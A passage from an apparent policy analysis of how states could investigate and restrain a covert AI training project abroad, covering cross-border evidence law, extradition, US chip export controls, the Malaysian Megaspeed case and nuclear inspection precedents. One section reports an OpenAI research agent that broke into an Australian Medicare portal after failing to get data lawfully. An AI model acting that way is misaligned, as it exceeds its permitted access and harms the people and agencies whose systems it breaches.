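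The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires providers to disclose data in their possession, custody or control wherever they store it. It settled a dispute that had reached the Supreme Court, in which Microsoft had refused to give prosecutors a customer's emails because it stored them in Dublin. The Act gives investigators data but no way to switch off a project's machines. It also does little against a project that owns its servers and uses no American provider, although if the project has an American parent company, a court can order the parent to produce records it controls.

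Foreign governments have a harder time because American law generally forbids US providers from giving them the contents of customers' files. The CLOUD Act lets the United States lift this ban by agreement, as it has for the United Kingdom and Australia. British and Australian police can send orders for evidence of serious crime directly to American providers, but may not use these orders to target Americans, anyone in the United States, or companies incorporated there.

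Without such an agreement, D's usual route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. D's prosecutors send a request to their justice ministry, which forwards it to C's. C's officials check the request against C's law and the treaty between the two countries. If they accept it and a local judge grants them a search warrant, C's police search the data centre and send the evidence to D.

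This procedure depends on C's consent. Treaties commonly let a state refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and C could claim such harm from a request about almost any large AI project. Even willing governments are slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average, which could be long enough for a training run to finish.

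Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets D's police obtain data stored abroad without asking the other country in two cases. They may read publicly available data wherever it is. They may also use a computer in D to obtain data stored in another member country if they have the lawful and voluntary consent of someone with the authority to disclose it. A manager in D who is entitled to share the training logs could therefore show them to the police, but an engineer who leaks the logs against orders probably lacks that authority. The article applies only among the convention's members, which do not include China or Russia.

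Both of those countries have signed the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It would oblige its members to help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not appear to have them yet. The United States did not sign when the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention also states that it does not entitle any country to exercise jurisdiction on another's territory, so D would still have to ask C for help.

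All these arrangements exist mainly for criminal cases, but the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws punish developers with fines and civil penalties. So if the AI Office suspects a company of breaking the AI Act, it generally can't use a treaty on criminal evidence to have C's police search the servers.

### Bringing suspects to trial

The same problem affects extradition, in which one state hands a suspect over to another for trial. Most treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries, usually one that carries at least a year in prison. Even if D made unlicensed training a serious crime, C's courts would not extradite the engineers unless C had a similar law.

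D may do better by looking for an ordinary crime. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions, which Canada did not share. In 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the essence of the accusation was fraud, which is a crime in both countries. The engineers in C may likewise have lied to a bank or a chip supplier.

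Even so, Meng never stood trial in the United States. She fought extradition until September 2021, when prosecutors agreed to defer the charges and she flew home. China had detained two Canadians within days of her arrest and released them when Canada released her. Extradition can therefore take years even when the host state is willing to help, and the suspect's own government may retaliate severely if it objects.

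Many states, including China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens at all. That leaves any prosecution to C.

### Laws that forbid cooperation

The host state can also make it illegal to help foreign investigators. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without the Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company that does so up to 5 million yuan and shut down its business.

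If C has a law like this, the manager who was willing to show D the training logs would break it by doing so. An American cloud company served with a warrant for files in C would have to disobey either the American judge or C's authorities.

American courts can order the production of evidence even when a foreign law forbids handing it over. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law of this kind did not take away that power, although judges should weigh the foreign state's interests. In 2019 an appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation into North Korean finances. The banks had argued that Chinese law required American investigators to request the records through the Chinese government.

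The fines worked as a threat because the banks had business in the United States that they wanted to keep. A company whose people, money and machines are all in C can obey the blocking law without losing anything. If C's government runs the project, the blocking law hardly matters, because C can refuse without it.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Two cases from 2026, neither involving a covert project, show how much depends on these ties. In the first, the United States restricted two models that Anthropic had announced publicly. In the second, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

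On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

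The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

One order to an American company cut off users in every country, and the US government did not need a warrant or a treaty to issue it. The order also hindered other regulators. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Mythos after the American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

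A could give a similar order to the company behind the project in C, and the company's directors at home might face prosecution if they ignored it. But in the American case, the Commerce Department knew which models it wanted to restrict, and Anthropic controlled the servers and was willing to comply. In C, the company would need its staff on site to switch off the machines, and C's government could stop them. The American order also covered only who could use the models. It did not require Anthropic to delete them or stop training new ones, which D would want a covert project to do.

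### The Medicare portal

Australia is an example of an affected state. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in Canberra), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

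Australia did not notice the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

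OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for others, using around 7,000 chips. The committee had no way to repeat that search.

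Australian authorities had full power over the Australian side of the incident. Services Australia could repair the portal and examine its own records, and parliamentary committees can normally summon people and documents within Australia. But a summons has no force in San Francisco, so the committee depended on Kwon's willingness to come. The agency's records could show what the agent had done to the portal, but only OpenAI had the instructions it had given the agent and the logs of the agent carrying them out. OpenAI offered to share supporting evidence. If it had refused, Australia could not have used its CLOUD Act agreement to target an American company's own data, and would probably have had to request mutual legal assistance from the United States.

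Such a request needs a suspected crime. Australian computer crime law can apply to an act committed abroad if its result occurs in Australia, which is consistent with the effects ground for jurisdiction. But the basic offence requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Intent and knowledge are hard to prove when the operators only asked for research on medical spending. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law.

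The Australian government was also considering whether to make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome this. A reporting law would give Australia a firm claim against a company with Australian customers, which could lose their business if it failed to report. A covert project in C would have no Australian customers to lose and strong reasons not to report.

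## US chip controls and the Malaysian data centres

A covert project can operate without foreign customers but not easily without chips. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, which gives the United States some influence over data centres that its officials can't enter. No other supplier state has gone as far in trying to govern how people use its chips abroad. A dispute over Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which came to a head in November 2026, is the best available test of how much US chip controls can achieve.

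### How American law follows a chip

Under American export law, an item can remain subject to American rules wherever it goes, even after it is sold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country that give the item a new user or a new use. A data centre in C may therefore need an American licence to sell its chips to another firm in C.

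TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so many of them never enter the United States. They are still covered by the foreign direct product rule, which the United States extended to AI chips in October 2022. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, written at the time, explains that the rule applies to any advanced AI chip made directly from American technology or software, or made even partly with American equipment. All chip factories use some American equipment, so the rule covered every advanced AI chip in the world.

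BIS can fine a company that breaks these rules, if the company has something to lose in the United States. In June 2026 BIS announced that the German engineering company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei.

The Entity List can hurt a company that has no presence in the United States. It names foreign parties, and anyone who wants to supply them with goods covered by American rules needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security usually refuses. The rule mainly restricts suppliers, who rarely want to risk losing their own access to American technology for one customer.

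### End-use checks

American officials can check whether a buyer is using goods as it promised by visiting the site, counting the machines and comparing serial numbers with shipping records. These end-use checks need the host state's consent. In China, for instance, the commerce ministry arranges and attends the visits.

Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to its "Unverified List", which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. C can still keep inspectors out, but its companies may lose their suppliers as a result.

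Even a successful check has limited value against a hidden project. An inspector who finds 20,000 chips in their racks learns that nobody has smuggled them out, but not who is using them over the internet or what for. Chips that reported their location would have the same limitation.

### The rule of November 2026

Renting was a large gap in the American controls. From 2022, Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips, but companies in Southeast Asia could buy them and rent them to Chinese customers, the technology policy expert Paul Triolo said in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026).

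In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Its replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while the public can still comment on it, until 19 January 2027.

The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. It therefore covers the Singapore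 subsidiary of a Chinese group.

A supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre checks its own customers and whether anyone from the listed places owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A law in C that forbids disclosing customers' details to foreigners would therefore make it harder for C's data centres to get chips.

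Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't help either, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together, and a digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data centre in C imports chips to serve local hospitals, then rents them to a Chinese company two years later. BIS treats this as a transfer within a country, although no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the operator must then get a licence even if someone else imported the chips, and American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. Suppliers must warn their customers about this.

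Data centres that already provided a large amount of computing power to companies from the listed places have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions".

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. When BIS decides on a licence, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to a separate article in The National Law Review (2026). This gives the United States a way to influence the host state as well as the company.

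### Applying the threshold

The threshold in section 744.24 is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips can calculate, adjusted for the precision of the numbers they handle. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre passes the threshold once companies from the listed places have access to 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A large AI project would easily exceed this. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

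The 20,000 H100s in C score about 317 million, 26 times the threshold. But whether they need a licence under section 744.24 depends on who uses them.

| Who uses the chips in C | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 700 | No, if no other company from a listed place uses the site or a linked one |
| A Chinese company rents 800 | Yes |
| Ten Chinese companies rent 80 each | Apparently yes, because the threshold counts their access together |
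| A French company trains its own model on all 20,000 | No |
| A French company trains a model on all 20,000 for a Chinese client | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop uses 800, only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls the fifth case indirect access. The last is an exception for systems that rank or suggest things, but not for models that generate text, images or software.

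An older control applies if a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) dates the control to November 2023 and reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force. BIS now interprets the control to cover any data centre outside China where one Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power.

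If the company behind the project is French, section 744.24 has no effect, however dangerous the model is. The company would need a licence to bring new chips into Malaysia, but that requirement depends on where the chips are going, not on what the company plans to train.

### The case against Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a cloud company based in Singapore. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres for its own servers. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China.

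Megaspeed faces allegations that it shipped restricted chips on to China and that Chinese companies remotely used restricted chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. It denies wrongdoing.

Malaysian law prohibited unauthorised re-exports of chips but not their remote use. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country or through it. According to Malay Mail's *Tengku Zafrul* (2025), Tengku Zafrul, then the trade minister, said the ministry had found no evidence of smuggling and wanted to spare Malaysian industry from secondary sanctions. But companies needed no permit to import the chips, and Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* noted that Chinese data centres could still bring them in for use inside Malaysia.

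In December 2025, Megaspeed said BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out several inspections over the previous six months and found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). Even if accurate, this mainly helps Megaspeed answer the claim that it moved chips to China. The ministry later said its visits were routine and that it had never cleared the company.

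The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed had bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. According to The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026), the newspaper alleged that the chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China. If a chip and its share of a server cost around $40,000, $4.8 billion would buy about 120,000 chips, six times as many as in the example of C. The New York Times also alleged that Speedmatrix ran chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

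A scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's links to a former Megaspeed executive drew much more attention to the allegations. On 10 November, the new Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had seen no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. He promised to assess any credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority.

On 12 November, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in the data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But he thought illegal re-exports would deserve scrutiny. The next day, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. It added that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export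 controls but expects companies to take them into account, The Business Times reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

Johari's statement shows how a host state can have full power over a building but no legal grounds to exercise that power, because Malaysian law allowed the remote use that the United States objected to.

### The US blacklists Megaspeed

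On 23 November, BIS added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its equipment as collateral, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The financing shows a commercial tie to Alibaba but doesn't prove that Alibaba used the chips.

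BIS also did not have to prove a violation. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and lower than what Johari wanted before opening an investigation. It lets BIS list companies quickly but makes mistakes more likely. MSFusion, another of the seven, denies that Megaspeed or its subsidiaries own any part of it, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*.

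Malaysia responded within a day. Its investment authority said it would advise all data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them services, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Less than two weeks earlier, Johari had seen no law that could be used against Speedmatrix. The advice didn't require a law because it left the decision to the operators, who had strong commercial reasons to follow it.

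Johari later said agencies were still verifying Speedmatrix's activities, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that Speedmatrix's chips had been switched off or removed.

### Singapore's investigation

Singapore was better placed to act because the equipment passed through its territory and someone had to declare its destination. Its police are investigating Megaspeed and six people over whether servers sent to Malaysia went on elsewhere, contrary to those declarations. The investigation began in 2025 and was still open in mid-November 2026.

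In a separate case in February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. As in the case of Huawei's finance chief, the alleged lie was already a crime under the prosecutors' own law, so they didn't need a law on AI or on American export controls. If Megaspeed told the truth in its paperwork and rented the computing power out remotely, Singapore may have no similar case against it.

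The United States does not seem to have given its partners much help. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from American authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that neither the United States nor Singapore had made a formal request. Investigators often have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting informants or a future trial. But the governments with police power over the sites and companies could do little with suspicions they knew mostly from the press.

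### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia also lacked basic information about its own data centres. Its regulations did not require them to reveal their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps Chinese business at 49 per cent of their services. BIS says its older control applies when a customer uses half of a data centre's computing power, and Nvidia's cap could keep a Chinese customer just below that level. But 49 per cent of 20,000 chips is 9,800, about 13 times the new threshold.

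The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Johari acknowledged in late November that his ministry didn't yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst at the Malaysian research firm MBSB Research thought this was understandable, because nobody had required operators to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. A company that only rents out space, power and cooling, as YTL says it does for its customers in Johor, may also have little idea who is using its tenants' machines.

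The government plans to require data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. Johari expects the requirements to provide customer information as well. *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* distinguishes this plan from a broader data centre bill, which the digital ministry expects to put before parliament in 2027.

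Such a law would have made the Speedmatrix affair easier to investigate. It would help much less with a covert AI project, because the announced plans would not make operators report what their customers are training. The duty to declare chips also applies only to those under American export controls. A project using Chinese chips could leave them out of its declaration, and Malaysia would have to detect the project in some other way, perhaps from its electricity use.

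### Objections to the rule

American lawyers doubt that BIS had the authority to make all of the rule. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over such services. WilmerHale points out that this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new statute. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

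BIS can reply that it is regulating chips, not services. A supplier who ships hardware to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies is still exporting hardware, and export law has long allowed controls based on an item's use. This argument is convincing for new shipments but much weaker for chips that arrived lawfully years ago. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the existing data centres would violate by missing the 90-day deadline.

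Even more contentiously, BIS says its 2023 control, which restricted chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, already covered data centres that mainly served such a company remotely. It invites companies that broke the control to come forward. The National Law Review predicts that this will surprise many companies, since BIS had appeared to tolerate the practice. If courts accept BIS's reading, companies may be liable for deals they thought were legal.

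Foreign governments have long objected to American controls that apply to goods abroad. In 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and a Dutch court ordered an American company's subsidiary to deliver its equipment despite the ban. President Reagan lifted the controls that November. The allies had their own industries and could resist. Malaysia says it has no duty to enforce American controls, but its government also said that data centres must comply with the new rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

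The controls may hurt host countries' economies and help Chinese chipmakers. Data centres made up 35 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. YTL's power company lost about an eighth of its market value in the week that the Megaspeed story broke. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the new rule would slow Chinese AI firms but was "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which now have the home market to themselves.

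The United States answers the charge of inconsistency mainly on security grounds. BIS (2026) says the rule stops companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and that the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate business. This answer is reasonable, because it makes little sense to forbid a Chinese company to buy a chip but let it rent the same chip in Johor. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers catch up. Triolo said that these chipmakers still couldn't meet demand and that Chinese developers preferred Nvidia, but that supply might change from 2027.

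### Whether supply can replace police power

The Malaysian case gives some support to the idea that a supplier state can act in the host's place. After the listing, the United States got much of the cooperation it wanted without a treaty, a warrant or a formal request. But Malaysia depends heavily on American chips, and its government had no stake in Speedmatrix. A host state running its own project would have much more reason to keep it going.

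Cutting off supplies also does not stop a project from using the chips it already has. Some will break, but probably too slowly to stop a training run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, chip faults interrupted the run roughly 250 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost less than 2 per cent of them. A blacklisted project with 20,000 chips could finish a run of several months and still have nearly all of them.

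BIS has been cautious about telling foreign data centres to switch machines off. In its May 2026 guidance, it told genuine data centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using chips already in place (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, 2026). The November rule is tougher, but the stated penalty for missing the deadline is still the loss of future supplies. BIS might also fine the operator, but it would then have to collect the money.

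The process was slow too. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it in November 2026. If the New York Times is right, the company kept buying chips until February 2026. A covert project could have trained several models in that time.

American leverage will weaken as other countries make better chips. The November rule is meant to slow this by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. It has less effect on chips that China designs and makes at home. If C's data centre used those chips, B would be China, and the United States would have no supplies to withhold.

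The controls' biggest weakness against dangerous AI is that they are meant to limit the computing power available to China and other rivals. They therefore depend on who the customer is, not on how carefully it trains its models. The rule doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, even by Chinese companies. In January 2026, the United States began to consider selling some advanced chips to China itself. Conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) protect the supply to American customers and require buyers to screen remote users. The United Arab Emirates got licence-free chips for its government and certain companies under a deal that includes investment in American data centres.

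The United States could use the same legal tools for safety, for example by requiring a licence for chips that will train very large models without outside testing. It would then have to apply the requirement to friendly countries and to American companies abroad, which would be much less popular in Washington than restricting China. Other affected states would still have no say. The committee that chose the seven companies consists of officials from five American departments, so D could only send them its evidence and hope they saw the project as a problem for the United States too.

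## How inspection treaties have dealt with hidden weapons programmes

Foreign inspectors don't need police powers to enter a site if the host government has agreed by treaty to admit them. Most governments have made such agreements for nuclear and chemical weapons, and several have broken them. In those cases, the outcome depended less on the inspectors' legal rights than on whether the host government wanted the truth known.

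### How nuclear inspections can miss a hidden site

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Treaty members other than the five recognised nuclear powers must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material and compare it with the state's records. They must check that the declaration is complete as well as correct, but they routinely visit only the places the state has declared.

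Iraq had an inspection agreement with the IAEA and evaded it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large covert nuclear weapons programme, part of it close to sites the IAEA had been inspecting, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, thinks Iraq might have produced a weapon in late 1993 if nobody had discovered the programme.

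Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that finding a clandestine facility usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA lacks. The agency depends on satellite images, published material and tips from governments. Another state is therefore likely to suspect a hidden facility first, but only the agency can demand access under the safeguards agreement.

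### Special inspections and the Romanian case

The IAEA's strongest tool in the standard agreement is the special inspection. Under paragraph 73, the agency may carry one out to check a special report from the state, or if it considers the state's information inadequate. A special inspection can include places the state never declared.

Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency can then visit additional places if the state agrees. If they disagree, they can go to arbitration. But the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without waiting for the arbitrators. The state then has a legal duty to open the site, but the inspectors have no power to force their way in if it refuses.

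After Romania's communist regime fell in December 1989, the new authorities discovered that it had secretly done laboratory research on reprocessing, which means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. On 29 April 1992 they reported this to the IAEA and asked for a special inspection, according to a letter that the United Nations (1992) circulated to its members. The research had produced only about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. The IAEA's Board informed the UN Security Council, but nobody punished Romania. The new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets and could gain trust by revealing them.

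### North Korea's refusal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, described what followed in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

Inspectors sampled the plutonium that North Korea had declared and the waste from reprocessing, and found that the two did not match. Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs, meaning that there had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere else. The samples also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, although they couldn't show whether the missing plutonium was a matter of grams or kilograms.

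The IAEA then received satellite pictures of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex from other governments, chiefly the United States. Its officials had visited one site in September 1992 and seen a single-storey building containing military equipment. Pictures taken during the building's construction showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping, that looked like a nuclear waste store. At the other site, workers had covered an apparent waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees.

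The waste mattered because it is hard to hide. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, hoping North Korea would find this easier to accept. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. Blix's staff showed the pictures to the Board in a closed session, and on 25 February the Board called on North Korea to grant access urgently. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

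In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The deal also let it put off the disputed inspections for years, and the IAEA never got its samples from the two waste sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the NPT the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

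The IAEA's request for a special inspection turned a technical dispute with North Korea about isotopes into a plain refusal, which other governments could recognise as a breach without trusting American intelligence. But the agency had no stronger right of access to invoke after that, and it does not appear to have requested a special inspection of an undeclared site since.

### What the Additional Protocol added

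The Iraqi and North Korean cases led the IAEA to adopt a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, factories for certain nuclear equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country, for instance by wiping surfaces for uranium particles. Asking to visit an undeclared place is therefore much more routine than it was in 1993.

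The host country can shield commercial or military secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. If it can't let them into a place outside its declared sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, such as by admitting them to a neighbouring property.

The protocol is also voluntary. Heinonen notes that none of the eight states whose non-compliance had come before the Board by 2020 had the protocol in force at the time. This might mean that the protocol deters cheating, or that states with something to hide avoid it. Refusing it isn't good evidence of guilt, since Brazil and Argentina had not adopted it by 2025 and few governments suspect them of building a bomb. A state can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2021 after applying it provisionally for five years. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office,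 points out that the agency's mandate can be as wide or as limited as the parties agree.

### The Syrian reactor at Dair Alzour

Syria had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, which it believed was a nuclear reactor. Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA of its suspicions. The agency received the allegation only in April 2008, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). By then, Syria had demolished what was left of the building and buried it.

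Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from the Israeli missiles. Syria also said the building had been a military site with no nuclear purpose, and refused to let the inspectors see the debris or three other locations possibly connected to the site. The IAEA replied, as it had to North Korea, that a site's military purpose did not exempt it from inspection.

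The IAEA spent three years working out what the building had been, mostly from pictures and records. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out the evidence. The building's dimensions were similar to those of the Yongbyon reactor. Its pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and a pipe returned the water to the river. Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant, but satellite pictures showed no connection to the plant until after the bombing, when Syria rearranged the pipes. The agency also thought that the uranium particles were unlikely to have come from missiles, given their shape and spread. It concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and it regretted that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

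On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. The Council took no action. The IAEA never asked for a special inspection, and Syria would probably have refused that too.

Inspectors got most of their answers from Syria's new government. Bashar al-Assad's regime fell in December 2024, and his successors gave the inspectors unrestricted access. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from 2024, 17 years after the strike, had already shown uranium particles at one of the three related locations. On 17 July 2026 Syria told the agency about an undeclared site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Inspectors found 73 tonnes of uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the agency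 also identified the plant that had made the fuel.

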